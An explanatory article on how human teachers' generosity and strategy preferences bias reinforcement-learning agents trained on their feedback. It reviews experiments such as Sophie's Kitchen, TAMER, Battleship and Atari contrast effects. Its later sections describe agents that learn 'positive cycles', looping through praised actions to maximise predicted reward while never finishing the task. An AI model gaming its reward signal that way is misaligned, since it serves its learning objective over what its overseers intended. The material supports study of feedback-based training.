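# How human teachers' biases pass into agents trained on their feedback: reward bias and preferential bias

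## Teaching an agent by feedback, and the two biases defined

In interactive reinforcement learning, a person watches a robot or software agent act and gives it feedback while it learns. The feedback can be a number, a key press that stands for "good" or "bad", or a spoken yes or no. It can replace or supplement the programmed reward of ordinary reinforcement learning. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes the method as attractive because it lets people who cannot program specify the behaviour they want.

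The drawback is that the agent's learning depends on its teacher's habits. Teachers tend to score an agent more generously than its behaviour merits, which is called reward bias. They may also favour their own way of doing the task, which is called preferential bias. Researchers have measured reward bias fairly well, but they have seldom tested directly whether a teacher's own strategy passes into an agent through feedback.

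### A robot, a table and a teacher

Suppose a robot has to move a cup and a plate from a table into a dishwasher. The *state* is the situation at one moment as the robot represents it, for example with the cup and plate on the table and the gripper empty. An *action* is one thing the robot can do in that state, such as picking up the cup or the plate, stowing whatever it holds, or waiting. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the robot learns by changing that rule. An engineer guides the learning with a *task reward*, which assigns a number to each combination of state and action. In this example, the reward is 1 whenever an object lands in the dishwasher and 0 otherwise.

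A robot that picks up the cup, stows it, picks up the plate and stows that too collects 0, 1, 0, 1. The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given point onwards, and later rewards usually count for less. The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward *t* steps ahead enters the sum multiplied by γ to the power *t*. In symbols, the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following policy π afterwards is

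$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where *R* is the reward function and the expectation averages over chance events, such as a slipping gripper.

With γ at 0.9, the robot's return is 0.9 + 0.729, or 1.629, and it is the same if the robot takes the plate first. If the robot waits one step before starting, the return drops to about 1.466. With γ at 1, waiting one step doesn't lower the return. With γ at 0, the robot counts only the next reward, and since lifting the cup and doing nothing both give a reward of 0, it has no reason to begin. An agent with a discount factor at or near 0 is called *myopic*.

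Now a person stands by the table and gives a score between −1 and +1 after every action. These scores are *human reward*. The teacher can see that lifting the cup is a sensible start and can give +0.5 for it before the cup reaches the dishwasher. This immediate reward is enough to make even the myopic robot start the task.

Designers seem to have relied on this. In their 2014 article, Knox and Stone observed that discount factors for programmed rewards rarely fall below 0.9, whereas systems that learned from human reward had used values such as 0.7 and 0.75, and in one line of work 0. One project used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead was discounted to roughly 0.134 of its full value.

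### What the agent does with a score

When a teacher gives an agent a score such as +0.5, the agent's designer has to decide how the agent should interpret it. The most obvious choice is to treat the score as reward and have the agent maximise its sum over time. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes an earlier agent of this kind, which Thomaz and Breazeal built for a virtual kitchen. It added the teacher's score to the task reward and maximised the discounted total.

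A designer can instead treat the score as a judgment of the action that already accounts for its consequences. A teacher who gives +0.5 for lifting the cup has already considered what will follow, so the robot doesn't need to add up future scores. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, also lists a relative version, in which the score indicates roughly how much better or worse the action was than the agent's current policy. A teacher would then praise the robot for lifting the cup while it is a beginner, but give little praise once it does so every time.

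The remaining option is to fit a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts the feedback people would give, including in states where they never gave any. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) notes that people then don't have to score every step. Designers can also fit a reward model to *pairwise comparisons*, in which a person says which of two behaviours is better instead of scoring them. The agent can either sum the predicted scores or take each one as a verdict, so a reward model works with both readings of the feedback.

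The standard example of a myopic agent with a reward model is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). Because people react late, TAMER first spreads each score over several recent actions, weighting them by an estimate of how long the teacher took to respond. It then uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a function Ĥ that predicts the score for any state and action. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted score and ignores everything after that, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. In the 2009 version, silence does not change the model, because the teacher may have stopped paying attention or left satisfied. That version also usually does without random exploration, because a teacher who keeps punishing a bad action lowers its predicted score until another action's score is higher. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) first tried the method on Tetris,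 where the agent cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game, about ten times faster than the best agents that learned without a teacher.

TAMER has a property that matters a good deal for the two biases. Its model does not have to reproduce the teacher's numbers. Knox and Stone state the ideal as a condition on order alone:

$$\hat H(s,a_1)>\hat H(s,a_2)\iff H(s,a_1)>H(s,a_2)$$

Here *H* is the score the teacher would really give. If the model ranks the actions within each state as the teacher does, the agent behaves as it would if it knew the teacher's scores perfectly.

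Whichever use the designer picks, the agent's success can be judged by two standards. Knox and Stone, in 2014, distinguish the *learning objective*, the quantity the agent maximises, from the *task objective*, what the teacher wants done. An agent can do very well by its learning objective and still leave the table uncleared. Biased scores are one cause of this mismatch.

### Where the names come from

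The pairing of reward bias and preferential bias comes from *Investigating the Effect of Human-in-the-Loop Teaching on Model Performance*, a master's thesis at Swansea University (Ford, 2023). Ford defines reward bias as a teacher's tendency to give inflated rewards to motivate the agent, much as teachers encourage human pupils. She defines preferential bias by the teacher's preferred strategy for completing the task, and her example is an agent that learns a game from someone who plays it one specific way each time. Neither term is settled in the field. Ford's research question was whether human feedback improves performance, and she did not set out to test the two biases. The scores in her study with the game Battleship leaned positive, but she judged the evidence insufficient to say whether this affected the agent.

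Ford's definition of reward bias includes a motive, encouragement, but no one can tell from the scores alone why a teacher gave them. It seems better to leave the motive out of the definition and treat it as one possible explanation. Ford also traces bias in general to the teacher's *mental model*, the internal picture of the task that a person forms through experience. That explains preferential bias well but generosity less well, because a teacher can understand the task perfectly and still be kind to a struggling agent.

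The definition of preferential bias also leaves out a step. Someone whose task strategy is to clear the cup first may not give lower scores to a robot that starts with the plate, and many people probably would not mind. For an agent that learns from feedback, the bias exists only if the preference shows up in the feedback.

*An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "reward bias" differently. It lists seven characteristics of human advice that can affect an agent, so that simulated teachers can imitate them. One is reward bias, which can be positive or negative because some advisors prefer to give positive feedback and others negative. Ford's reward bias corresponds only to the positive kind, and only loosely, since a preference for praise is part of a person's teaching style, while inflation means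 that scores exceed what the behaviour merits.

Bignold and colleagues do not list preferential bias. Their closest term is *cognitive bias*, which covers an advisor's preconceptions about the agent and the limits of the advisor's own knowledge. People tend to advise on the parts of a task they know and neglect the rest. This overlaps with Ford's term, since a teacher who knows only one way to load a dishwasher will probably reward only that way. But ignorance shows up mainly as missing advice, while a teacher with a preferential bias may know every alternative and still give it a low score.

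Metz and colleagues condense the quality criteria they found in the literature into seven, and they place "reward bias", "asymmetry" and "cognitive bias" under one of these, *unbiasedness*. By "asymmetry" they mean the tendency to give more positive than negative ratings, so it is closest to what Ford calls reward bias. They use "reward bias" more loosely when discussing measurement, for the gap between human feedback and a reference set with known values.

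| Term | Ford | Bignold and colleagues | Metz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward bias | Scores inflated to encourage the agent | A leaning to positive or to negative feedback | A gap between human feedback and a reference |
| Nearest term for generosity | Reward bias | Positive reward bias | Asymmetry |
| Nearest term for favouring one's own way | Preferential bias | Cognitive bias, in part | Cognitive bias, in part |

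Without an adjective, "reward bias" is best kept for the generous kind, since that is the tendency with the most evidence behind it.

A deeper objection to the word "bias" in Ford's second term is that the teacher's preference can be the very thing the agent is supposed to learn. Knox and Stone (2009) expected teaching by feedback to have several benefits, one being that ordinary users could train the policies they prefer. One of the running examples in Metz and colleagues is a household robot that has to learn where its new owners like their things put away. Favouring one way of clearing a table is a bias only relative to a standard that ranks the ways equally or in a different order, such as a task reward or the wishes of the robot's other users.

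### Bias is not noise

Human scores wobble. A teacher presses the wrong key, looks away, or gives 0.4 today for what earned 0.6 yesterday. Errors of this sort are *noise*, and they do not favour any direction. A bias is an error that does. One can write a teacher's score for action *a* in state *s* as

$$h(s,a)=m(s,a)+c+p(s,a)+\varepsilon$$

where *m* is what the action merits, *c* is the teacher's general generosity, *p* is the extra credit or penalty that an action gets for fitting or not fitting the teacher's favourite strategy, and ε is noise with an average of zero. Averaging *n* independent scores for the same action shrinks the typical size of the noise by a factor of √*n*. It does nothing to *c* or *p*.

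Suppose lifting the plate deserves a score of 0.5, but a generous teacher adds 0.3, so the teacher's scores average 0.8 in the long run. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of four scores will typically miss 0.8 by about 0.2, and the average of a hundred by about 0.04. More feedback from this teacher therefore tends to bring the agent's estimate closer to 0.8, which is 0.3 too high.

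Metz and colleagues make the same distinction between *precision*, meaning low variance, and *unbiasedness*, meaning low systematic error. Researchers can estimate the variance by asking a person to score the same behaviour several times and measuring how much the scores differ. Repetition doesn't reveal bias, because a teacher can be consistently wrong. Measuring bias requires a reference, such as a set of behaviours whose correct scores are already known, and there is usually none when human feedback is the only source of reward. Without a reference, a high share of positive scores does not by itself prove inflation, because the agent may have been doing well.

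Adding teachers helps to the extent that their errors differ. If one teacher always starts with the cup and another with the plate, their preferences may cancel out when their feedback is averaged. But the average will still be too generous if nearly all the teachers are too generous with rewards.

For simplicity, the formula treats *c* as a constant. Knox and Stone thought it likely that teachers expect more for the same reward as the agent improves, though in 2009 they had not tested this. If so, teachers would become less generous over a session, and early and late scores would not be directly comparable.

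### Level and ranking

The two biases differ mainly in that reward bias concerns the level of the scores, while preferential bias concerns which behaviour gets the higher score. For the table-clearing robot, the task reward gives the same return whichever object it clears first, so lifting the cup and lifting the plate merit the same score.

| First action | Merit | Generous teacher | Cup-first teacher | Generous and cup-first |
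|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the cup | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Lift the plate | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Wait | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The generous teacher adds 0.3 to every score. Lifting either object still beats waiting by the same margin, so a TAMER agent, which only compares the actions open to it in a state, behaves no differently. The cup-first teacher is not generous, because the three scores have the same average as the merits. But this teacher's robot will reach for the cup first every time, even though the task doesn't require that order. Here the preference only breaks a tie, but it can also overturn a real difference in merit. If the robot could save a trip by carrying the cup on the plate, a teacher who likes to carry things singly might give that a lower score and train a slower robot.

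The level of the scores matters more to an agent that adds them up over time, because each extra step adds more of the teacher's generosity to the total. Even for a myopic agent, level and ranking are not completely separate, because scales have a maximum. If a teacher adds 0.3 to the scores of two actions that merit 0.8 and 0.9, and the scale stops at 1.0, both actions score 1.0. Coarse interfaces make such ties more likely. In the experiments in their 2014 article, Knox and Stone gave teachers two keys, worth +1 and −1, and told them that pressing faster made the feedback stronger. A kind teacher who pressed the positive key at the same rate for a passable action and a good one would have given the agent no way to tell them apart. Generosity that a teacher reserves for one way of doing the task changes the ranking, so it counts as preferential bias even if the motive is kind.

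## How much human teachers inflate their rewards

Ford supports her definition of reward bias with a figure from an older experiment, in which 69.8% of the rewards people gave to a simulated robot were positive. The figure matches the average across participants that Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal reported in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), but it only measures the share of rewards that were positive, regardless of their size.

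### Sophie's Kitchen

The experiment used a video game, Sophie's Kitchen, in which the player trains a robot to bake a cake. The robot stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. It has to put flour and eggs into a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. At each step it can turn, pick something up, put something down or use one object on another. The game has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, bring a programmed reward of −1 and send the robot back to the start.

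The robot learned by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. Its discount factor was 0.75. Players could send a reward between −1 and +1 at any moment by dragging the mouse up for a positive reward (green) or down for a negative one (red). They could also click on an object to show what the reward was about. The learning algorithm did not use these clicks. Thomaz and colleagues recorded them only to find out what players were trying to communicate.

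Eighteen people each trained the robot for as long as they thought necessary. The experimenters then tested how much of the cake it could bake alone and paid each player between $5 and $10 according to the result. All but one player succeeded.

Thomaz and colleagues initially suspected that most rewards were positive simply because the robot improved, so they checked the first quarter of each session, well before the robot behaved correctly. Most players were already giving more positive than negative rewards. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), put the number at 16 of the 18. This is better evidence of inflation than the 69.8%, but it is still indirect, because nobody scored the robot's actions independently and even an untrained robot moving at random will sometimes do something useful, such as picking up the flour.

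Another complication is that many players used rewards to tell the robot what to do next. A player commenting on the robot's last action should click on the object the robot has just used, but for 8 of the 18 players, fewer than half of the object-specific rewards were for that object. Thomaz and colleagues also looked for rewards that could only be guidance. When the robot faces the shelf and the shelf holds an empty bowl, the bowl doesn't yet reflect any progress, so a positive reward for it must mean something like "take this". Fifteen players gave rewards to the empty bowl or tray on the shelf.

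Suppose the robot has just put down the spoon for no good reason, and the player sends a green message about the bowl. The log records a positive reward, and the algorithm credits it to putting down the spoon. Some of the 69.8% is therefore probably guidance rather than leniency, and Thomaz and colleagues did not separate the two. The first quarter provides the best evidence of leniency, but guidance was probably also most common then, because many players tried object-specific rewards early on and gave them up when they seemed to have no effect. The robot learns the wrong thing either way, since it receives a positive reward for an action that didn't merit one, but a researcher who treats all of these rewards as leniency will overestimate how lenient the players were.

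The players also gave rewards more often as training went on, though Thomaz and colleagues had expected them to tire of it. The number of rewards per action averaged 0.77 over the session, but it rose during the first three quarters and for many players approached or passed one. Players said in interviews that they had come to realise their feedback was helping, even when the robot showed no immediate response. The rise in frequency doesn't show whether the share of positive rewards changed.

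### Praise for agents that play badly

Knox and Stone examined the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER, the myopic agent that predicts its teacher's rewards. Of these, 27 had taught it Tetris and 19 had taught it *mountain car*, a task in which a simulated car has to accelerate back and forth across two hills to reach the top of one. Over the whole session, 45 of the 46 gave more positive reward than negative, and the remaining person, who taught mountain car, gave equal amounts. These totals cover whole sessions, though, and a positive reward is easier to call inflated when the agent is plainly failing.

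Eight of the Tetris agents cleared fewer than 10 lines a game, and many of those averaged less than one. Their teachers still gave more positive reward than negative. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) cites this result as 17% of the participants in a Tetris task, but Knox and Stone give no percentage. Eight is 17% of all 46 trainers, including the 19 who taught a different task, and 30% of the 27 Tetris trainers. Neither percentage is a good measure of generosity, because both depend mainly on how many agents turned out badly. It is more informative that all eight teachers of these agents were positive on balance. But praise for bad moves could also be one reason the agents never improved.

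The 27 Tetris trainers were one group in a larger experiment. In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues tested whether people give different feedback when they believe they are teaching. They told the 27 trainers that the agent was learning from them, and told another 30 people that they were critiquing a recording of a learning agent. Everyone rated each block placement with two keys, and repeated presses strengthened the rating up to a limit of 4 in either direction. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how well an agent played after learning from it.

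In a second experiment with 79 people, some agents were programmed to misbehave in response to the teacher. When the teacher gave feedback less often, these agents were more likely to choose a placement they predicted the teacher would like less. Other agents misbehaved on a schedule taken from a different person's session, and control agents always chose the placement they predicted the teacher would like most. In every condition of both experiments, teachers gave more positive than negative reward per step on average, although the instructions differed. Knox and colleagues asked people in the first experiment to press a key when the agent made a good or bad move, and in the second to do so when they felt it necessary to reward or punish the agent.

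These figures are group averages, and the agents must have earned some of the praise. In one test late in the second experiment, 47 of the 79 agents cleared more than 100 lines a game, while 23 cleared at most one.

In their 2014 article, Knox and Stone call the balance of positive to negative rewards *reward positivity*. It varies with the agent people teach. For their 2012 paper, they recruited 42 people online to guide a simulated robot through a grid of 30 cells, and varied the agent's discount factor between groups. Only 66.7% of these teachers gave more positive than negative reward, and the ratio of positive to negative tended to be lower where the discount factor was higher. Too much praise can keep an agent with a high discount factor from its goal, so Knox and Stone suspected that people adjusted their feedback to get the robot moving. One participant, whose agent had a discount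 factor of 0.9, reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." A teacher's generosity, the *c* in the formula for a biased score, therefore seems to depend on the agent as well as the teacher.

### Ford's Battleship experiment

Ford could compare human scores with a programmed reward for the same game, Battleship. In her version, each player has ten ships hidden on a board of 100 squares. Players take turns firing at a square and learn whether they hit anything, and the first to sink the other's fleet wins. Ford's agent had already learned to play over millions of training runs. Its programmed reward was +1 for a hit, −0.1 for a miss, −1 for an invalid move such as firing at the same square twice, and 0 for losing the game.

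Twenty participants each played five games against this agent. Each then watched it play a complete game without an opponent and typed a score between −1 and +1, to one decimal place, after each shot. Ford told them to use positive scores for good actions and negative scores for bad ones, but didn't tell them the programmed values. They gave about 95 scores each, or roughly 2,000 in total, and the agent continued training on these scores. The participants also played five games each against the retrained agent, so each version played 100 games.

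To compare the rewards, Ford took one training epoch, in which the human scores came from a single participant. In that epoch 76.86% of the programmed rewards were below zero, compared with 15.05% of the human ones. Yet the average programmed reward was 0.14 and the average human reward was 0.17. The averages are so close because a miss costs very little. If every negative programmed reward had been a miss and every other one a hit, the average would have been

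$$0.7686\times(-0.1)+0.2314\times 1\approx 0.15$$

and a few invalid moves at −1 would bring this down to 0.14. The programmed reward consists of many tiny penalties and a smaller number of large prizes. The human teacher mostly gave mild approval. For the average to come out at 0.17, the scores that were not negative must themselves have averaged somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4. The inflation therefore lay much more in the sign of the scores than in their average.

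Even the sign may not have been inflated. The ships cover 20 of the 100 squares, so a random first shot has an 80% chance of missing, and good players miss often too. A teacher who gives +0.2 to a sensible shot that misses is scoring the decision, while the programmed reward depends only on the result. Ford suggested that a near miss might deserve slightly more than a wide one. In any case, one participant's scores are not enough to establish a general tendency.

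Ford concluded that the feedback had improved the agent.

| Result | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of wins to losses | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Approximate wins in 100 games | 52 | 57 |
| Average steps per game | 59.1 | 56.3 |
| Fewest and most steps | 46 and 70 | 47 and 65 |

The retrained agent won about five more games than the other agent, or roughly 10% more. Ford writes that it won 18% more, but that figure compares the agents' win-loss ratios (1.3 and 1.1). If two equally good agents each played 100 games, their totals would typically differ by about seven wins by chance, so the result is no evidence that one agent was better. It is probably weaker still because each participant played several of the games, so the results aren't independent.

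The order of play is another problem, because everyone played the original agent first. Ford acknowledges that people may have been tired by the time they played the retrained agent, but practice could also have made them harder to beat. Ford is also unclear about how much training the retrained agent had received, writing in one place that all the participants had trained it before anyone played against it, and in another that each person played both agents in one sitting. If the latter is true, the early participants played an agent that had received only a fraction of the feedback.

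A more specific result also suggests that the agent's play changed. The rules require at least one empty square between ships, so firing at a square next to a sunken ship is pointless. The original agent did this several times, but Ford found no such shots in the retrained agent's 100 games. She thinks participants probably punished these shots. She may well be right, but that would show that the agent had learned a consequence of the rules, which every competent teacher would want it to learn.

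Ford's experiment did not test for preferential bias. Some people search a Battleship board in a regular pattern, and others fire on hunches. To test for preferential bias, Ford would have had to record how each participant liked to search and then check whether the agent's shots became more like theirs. All twenty participants also trained the same agent, so any differences between their preferences could have cancelled out.

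### When people underrate an agent

People don't always rate agents too generously. In *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested whether feedback to agents shows a *contrast effect*, in which a judgment shifts away from what the person has just seen. They recruited 900 people for six randomised trials through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person watched two videos of agents playing an Atari game and rated each performance from 1 ("Terrible") to 5 ("Excellent"). The first video showed a beginner, an expert or an agent of middling skill, depending on the group. The second always showed a middling agent.

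The main trials used Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout, with the game score hidden. In all three games, people who had just watched an expert rated the middling agent lower than the control group did, and those who had just watched a beginner rated it higher. Ramesh and colleagues removed participants who failed an attention check, leaving about 660 of the 900. The control group's rating came from the first video they saw, while the other groups' ratings came from their second. People might rate a second video differently whatever it shows, but this alone can't explain the result, because the ratings moved in opposite directions after a beginner and after an expert.

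The remaining three trials all used Pong, and the effect was less clear in two of them. When participants could see the game score, watching a beginner still raised their ratings of the middling agent, but watching an expert no longer lowered them by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.069). The effect was present for an agent 60% of the way through its training, as it had been at 40% in the main trial, but there was no clear effect at 80%. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that by then people could hardly tell the agent from the expert.

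Viewers who had nothing to compare the beginners with gave them average ratings of 1.94 in Pong, 2.12 in Beam Rider and 1.16 in Breakout, so most thought the beginners were poor or terrible. The Tetris trainers, by contrast, stayed positive towards agents that could barely clear a line. The format may explain some of the difference. An Atari viewer gave one rating for a whole game, on a scale with a word for each number, while a Tetris trainer reacted to individual moves and could like quite a few of them even in a game that went badly.

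Ramesh and colleagues then used simulated teachers to estimate how contrast effects might affect learning. To imitate a teacher who becomes harder to please, they multiplied the Atari game's own reward by a factor that started at 1 and fell as the agent's best score rose. The factor fell either linearly or exponentially. The simulated teacher adjusted it at every new high score, every 2 million steps, or once, halfway through training. The table gives some of the average scores over the last million of 10 million training steps.

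| Game | Unchanged reward | Adjusted once, linear | Adjusted at each high score, linear | Adjusted at each high score, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.4 | 16.0 | −20.3 | −6.8 |
| Breakout | 24.2 | 40.9 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Space Invaders | 83.1 | 99.8 | 3.4 | 43.8 |
| Beam Rider | 489.4 | 988.5 | 527.5 | 239.7 |

Ramesh and colleagues report that performance fell by up to 98%. The loss was that large in Breakout, where the final score was 0.3 or 0.4 under every exponential condition. But a single linear adjustment halfway through training gave better scores than the unchanged reward in all four games, and it doubled the score in Beam Rider. Such a large gain from a supposedly harmful change suggests that the results depend on more than the teacher's strictness.

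The simulated teacher is also a rough stand-in for the people in the video trials. Those people became harsher after watching a strong agent and kinder after watching a weak one, but the simulated teacher's factor could only fall. The experiments with people are good evidence that a teacher's standard shifts, but the simulations are much weaker evidence of how much damage this does.

Two findings make it harder to treat teachers' generosity as constant over a session. Ramesh and colleagues cite earlier work by Isbell and Shelton on Cobot, an agent in a text-based online world, whose users gave it exponentially less reward as it improved. In Sophie's Kitchen, people gave rewards more often as training went on. Both findings concern the amount of reward rather than its accuracy, and the settings were very different, so they don't directly contradict each other.

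### Why teachers are generous

Ford's explanation, that people inflate rewards to motivate the agent, comes from Thomaz and colleagues, who offered it as a hypothesis. They thought people might treat the robot as a social being and feel bad about punishing it. Several players also said in interviews that they expected the robot to learn better from positive feedback, which someone could believe without having any feelings for the robot.

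The Tetris experiments suggest that the wish to encourage a learner doesn't fully explain why people give more positive than negative reward. In the first experiment, 30 of the 57 people believed they were watching a recording, which they couldn't encourage, and this group also gave more positive than negative reward. Knox and colleagues did not report whether this bias was as strong as among the people who knew they were teaching, so encouragement could have added to it. People may also be polite to a recording out of habit.

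Eggers and colleagues tested whether affection for a robot contributes to inflated rewards. Fourteen people watched recorded clips of a robot arm trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in the right place, and pressed one key for positive feedback and another for negative. They did this for two versions of the robot, which differed only in the face on an attached screen. One face had large eyes set low, like a baby's, and the other had smaller eyes set higher. Participants found the babyish face clearly cuter.

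The average ratio of positive to negative feedback was 2.65 for the cute robot and 1.71 for the plainer one, even though the robot failed in half of the clips each person saw. The difference fits the affection hypothesis, but ratios varied widely between people and a one-tailed test gave p = 0.061. Eggers and colleagues rightly call this a trend when they report it, although their conclusion calls it a statistical effect. The robot's gripper also broke during the study, and participants tended to rate whichever robot they saw first more favourably. Feedback on the plainer robot also leaned positive, which matches the older results, although a failed attempt can still contain many competent movements.

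Thomaz and colleagues also suggested that players may stop punishing a Q-learning agent because it doesn't visibly react, which leads them to conclude that it is ignoring them. The grid-world participant who switched to the punishment key because it was the only one that worked fits this idea, since people presumably use whatever seems to have an effect. But TAMER should respond to punishment faster than a Q-learner, and nearly all of its trainers favored positive feedback too. To investigate, Thomaz and colleagues planned a new version of Sophie's Kitchen in which the robot would, where possible, undo its last action after a negative reward. Players would also have separate ways to give guidance and encouragement, so that neither would count as feedback on the task.

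Some of this generosity could come from contrast effects rather than a wish to be kind. Ramesh and colleagues found that people overrate an agent after watching a worse one, and teachers of a steadily improving learner have always just seen it perform worse. The two explanations differ when a learner does well and then relapses, because a teacher who compares it with its earlier performance should mark it down harshly, while one who wants to encourage it should be especially gentle. None of these experiments followed teachers through such a relapse and compared their scores with an independent measure of merit.

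## What inflated rewards do to a learning agent

If a teacher scores a table-clearing robot too generously, a reward model fitted to those scores will also predict scores that are too high. The robot doesn't become lenient itself, since it never rates anyone. The effect on its behaviour depends on how it uses the predictions, and sometimes its behaviour doesn't change at all. When inflation does harm, the robot either gets stuck repeating a loop of praised actions or settles for the first passable action it finds.

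### When inflation is harmless

Suppose people keep bringing dirty dishes to the robot's table, so that the job never ends, and a generous teacher adds the same amount *b* to every score. The return from any action then becomes

$$Q'(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\gamma^t\left(R(s_t,a_t)+b\right)\right]=Q(s,a)+\frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

With *b* at 0.3 and γ at 0.9, every value rises by 3. An action worth 2.0 now appears to be worth 5.0, and one worth 1.5 appears to be worth 4.5. Because the increase is the same for every action and every policy, the best policy stays the best. Knox and Stone point out that this holds for *continuing* tasks, which have no end.

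An *episodic* task ends when the agent reaches a goal or fails, and the agent then collects nothing more from that attempt. Over *n* steps, the teacher's generosity adds up to

$$b\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

which grows with *n*. With the same numbers, a robot that finishes in 5 steps collects a bonus of about 1.23, and one that takes 50 steps collects about 2.98. The teacher is in effect paying the robot to take its time. A fully myopic agent doesn't respond to this, because it never adds up the bonus.

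### How a positive cycle keeps an agent from its goal

The robot is now one step from its goal. Reaching the goal merits 0.7 and ends the episode, while each step of wandering merits 0. A teacher who adds 0.3 to every score gives 1 for the goal and 0.3 for each step of wandering. The robot would go straight to the goal under the merited scores, whatever its discount factor γ, but under the inflated scores it has to compare 1 with the value of wandering forever, which is 0.3/(1 − γ).

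| Discount factor | Value of wandering for ever | Value of going to the goal | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 1 | Goal |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | Goal |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 0.9 | 3 | 1 | Wandering |
| 0.99 | 30 | 1 | Wandering |

Once γ exceeds 0.7, the robot avoids the goal. It can't do better by wandering for a while and then finishing, because the value of that plan always lies between the value of finishing now and the value of never finishing.

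The teacher can't fix this by giving a bigger reward at the goal. With γ at 0.99, that reward would have to be more than 30, but the scale stops at 1. With γ at 1, no finite reward is large enough.

A positive cycle is any sequence of actions that brings the agent back to where it started and earns scores that add up to more than zero. Wandering is the simplest example. Researchers working on programmed rewards described such loops in the late 1990s. Knox and Stone, who call them *positive circuits*, later connected them with people's tendency to praise.

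The loop is no longer the better choice if the robot returns to its starting place and continues the task each time it reaches the goal. With γ at 0.9, wandering is still worth 3, but moving toward the goal at every step, for a reward of 1 each time, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. This result depends on the teacher rewarding every step toward the goal equally. If the route takes 19 steps, and the teacher gives 0.2 for each of the first 18 and 1 for the last, the reward averages about 0.24 a step. An agent with a discount factor close to 1 would still prefer a loop that gives 0.3 a step.

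### What happened when people taught such agents

Knox and Stone first tested the problem in 2012. They took reward models from the 19 people who had taught TAMER to drive the mountain car, and trained new agents on each model at discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent trained for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps. By the end of training, the car failed to reach the top under all 19 models with a discount factor of 1, and under 18 with a factor of 0.99. Many of these agents had driven well at first. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents with a factor of 1, and each kept cycling through roughly the same states.

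For every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per episode with a discount factor of 1 than with a factor of 0. With a factor of 1, it did better on its learning objective but failed completely at the task its teacher intended.

Those 19 people had been teaching a myopic agent, though, and might have given different scores to an agent that plans ahead. The grid-world experiment with 42 people addressed this objection by having each person teach an agent live at one of five discount factors. The shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. Training stopped when the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

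The agent, VI-TAMER, predicted its teacher's scores as TAMER did, but then calculated long-term values from those predictions. It recalculated the values of all 30 cells about 40 times per step, so it was nearly always following the best plan for the scores it had received so far. If it failed, the cause was probably its objective rather than poor planning.

Success fell as the discount factor rose. The share of agents that reached the goal all five times differed significantly between factors of 0 and 1 (p = 0.0006) and between 0 and 0.9 (p = 0.03), but not between 0 and 0.7 (p = 0.44). The groups had only seven to ten people each, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

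Knox and Stone searched the 42 reward models for positive cycles and found at least one in 35 of them (83.3%). An earlier paper, *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013), gives this figure as 66.7%, but the 2014 article reports 66.7% as the share of teachers who gave more praise than punishment. Half of the teachers who gave more punishment than praise also created a positive cycle. A teacher can punish most of what a robot does and still create one if a few praised moves bring the robot back to the same cell.

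At each discount factor, the agents that never reached the goal received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than those that reached it. Too much praise probably caused some of these failures. But an agent that finds a loop of praised moves also collects more praise by repeating it, so failure could explain some of the difference.

For the 2013 paper, Knox and Stone repeated the experiment as a continuing task. Reaching the goal put the robot back at the start, and the value it assigned to finishing one round included the rewards of the next. They had usable data from 107 people, and the discount factors below 1 gave similar results. At 0.99, 19 of 23 agents reached the goal five times within 300 steps, the highest share in any group. At 1, only 12 of 23 did. A factor of 1 makes little sense in a task without an end, because the total reward can become infinite. Heavy praise was no longer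 associated with failure, and at factors up to 0.9 the more successful agents had received proportionally more of it.

These results also show why a designer might not want to make every agent myopic just to avoid positive cycles. Knox and Stone started the successful agents from each of ten cells off the usual route. Of the 19 agents that had learned with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 found the goal from every cell. They then blocked the shortest route two cells below the goal. Nine of the 19 found a way round within 100 steps, compared with one of 14 at a factor of 0.9, one of 12 at 1, and none at factors below 0.9.

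An agent that has learned only which move its teacher prefers in each cell has no guidance when that move is blocked, but an agent that has learned how valuable the goal is can look for another route. Results from the test that starts agents in unfamiliar cells are harder to interpret than those from the blocked-route test, because agents with different discount factors may have visited those cells more or less often during training.

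### Positive cycles without general generosity

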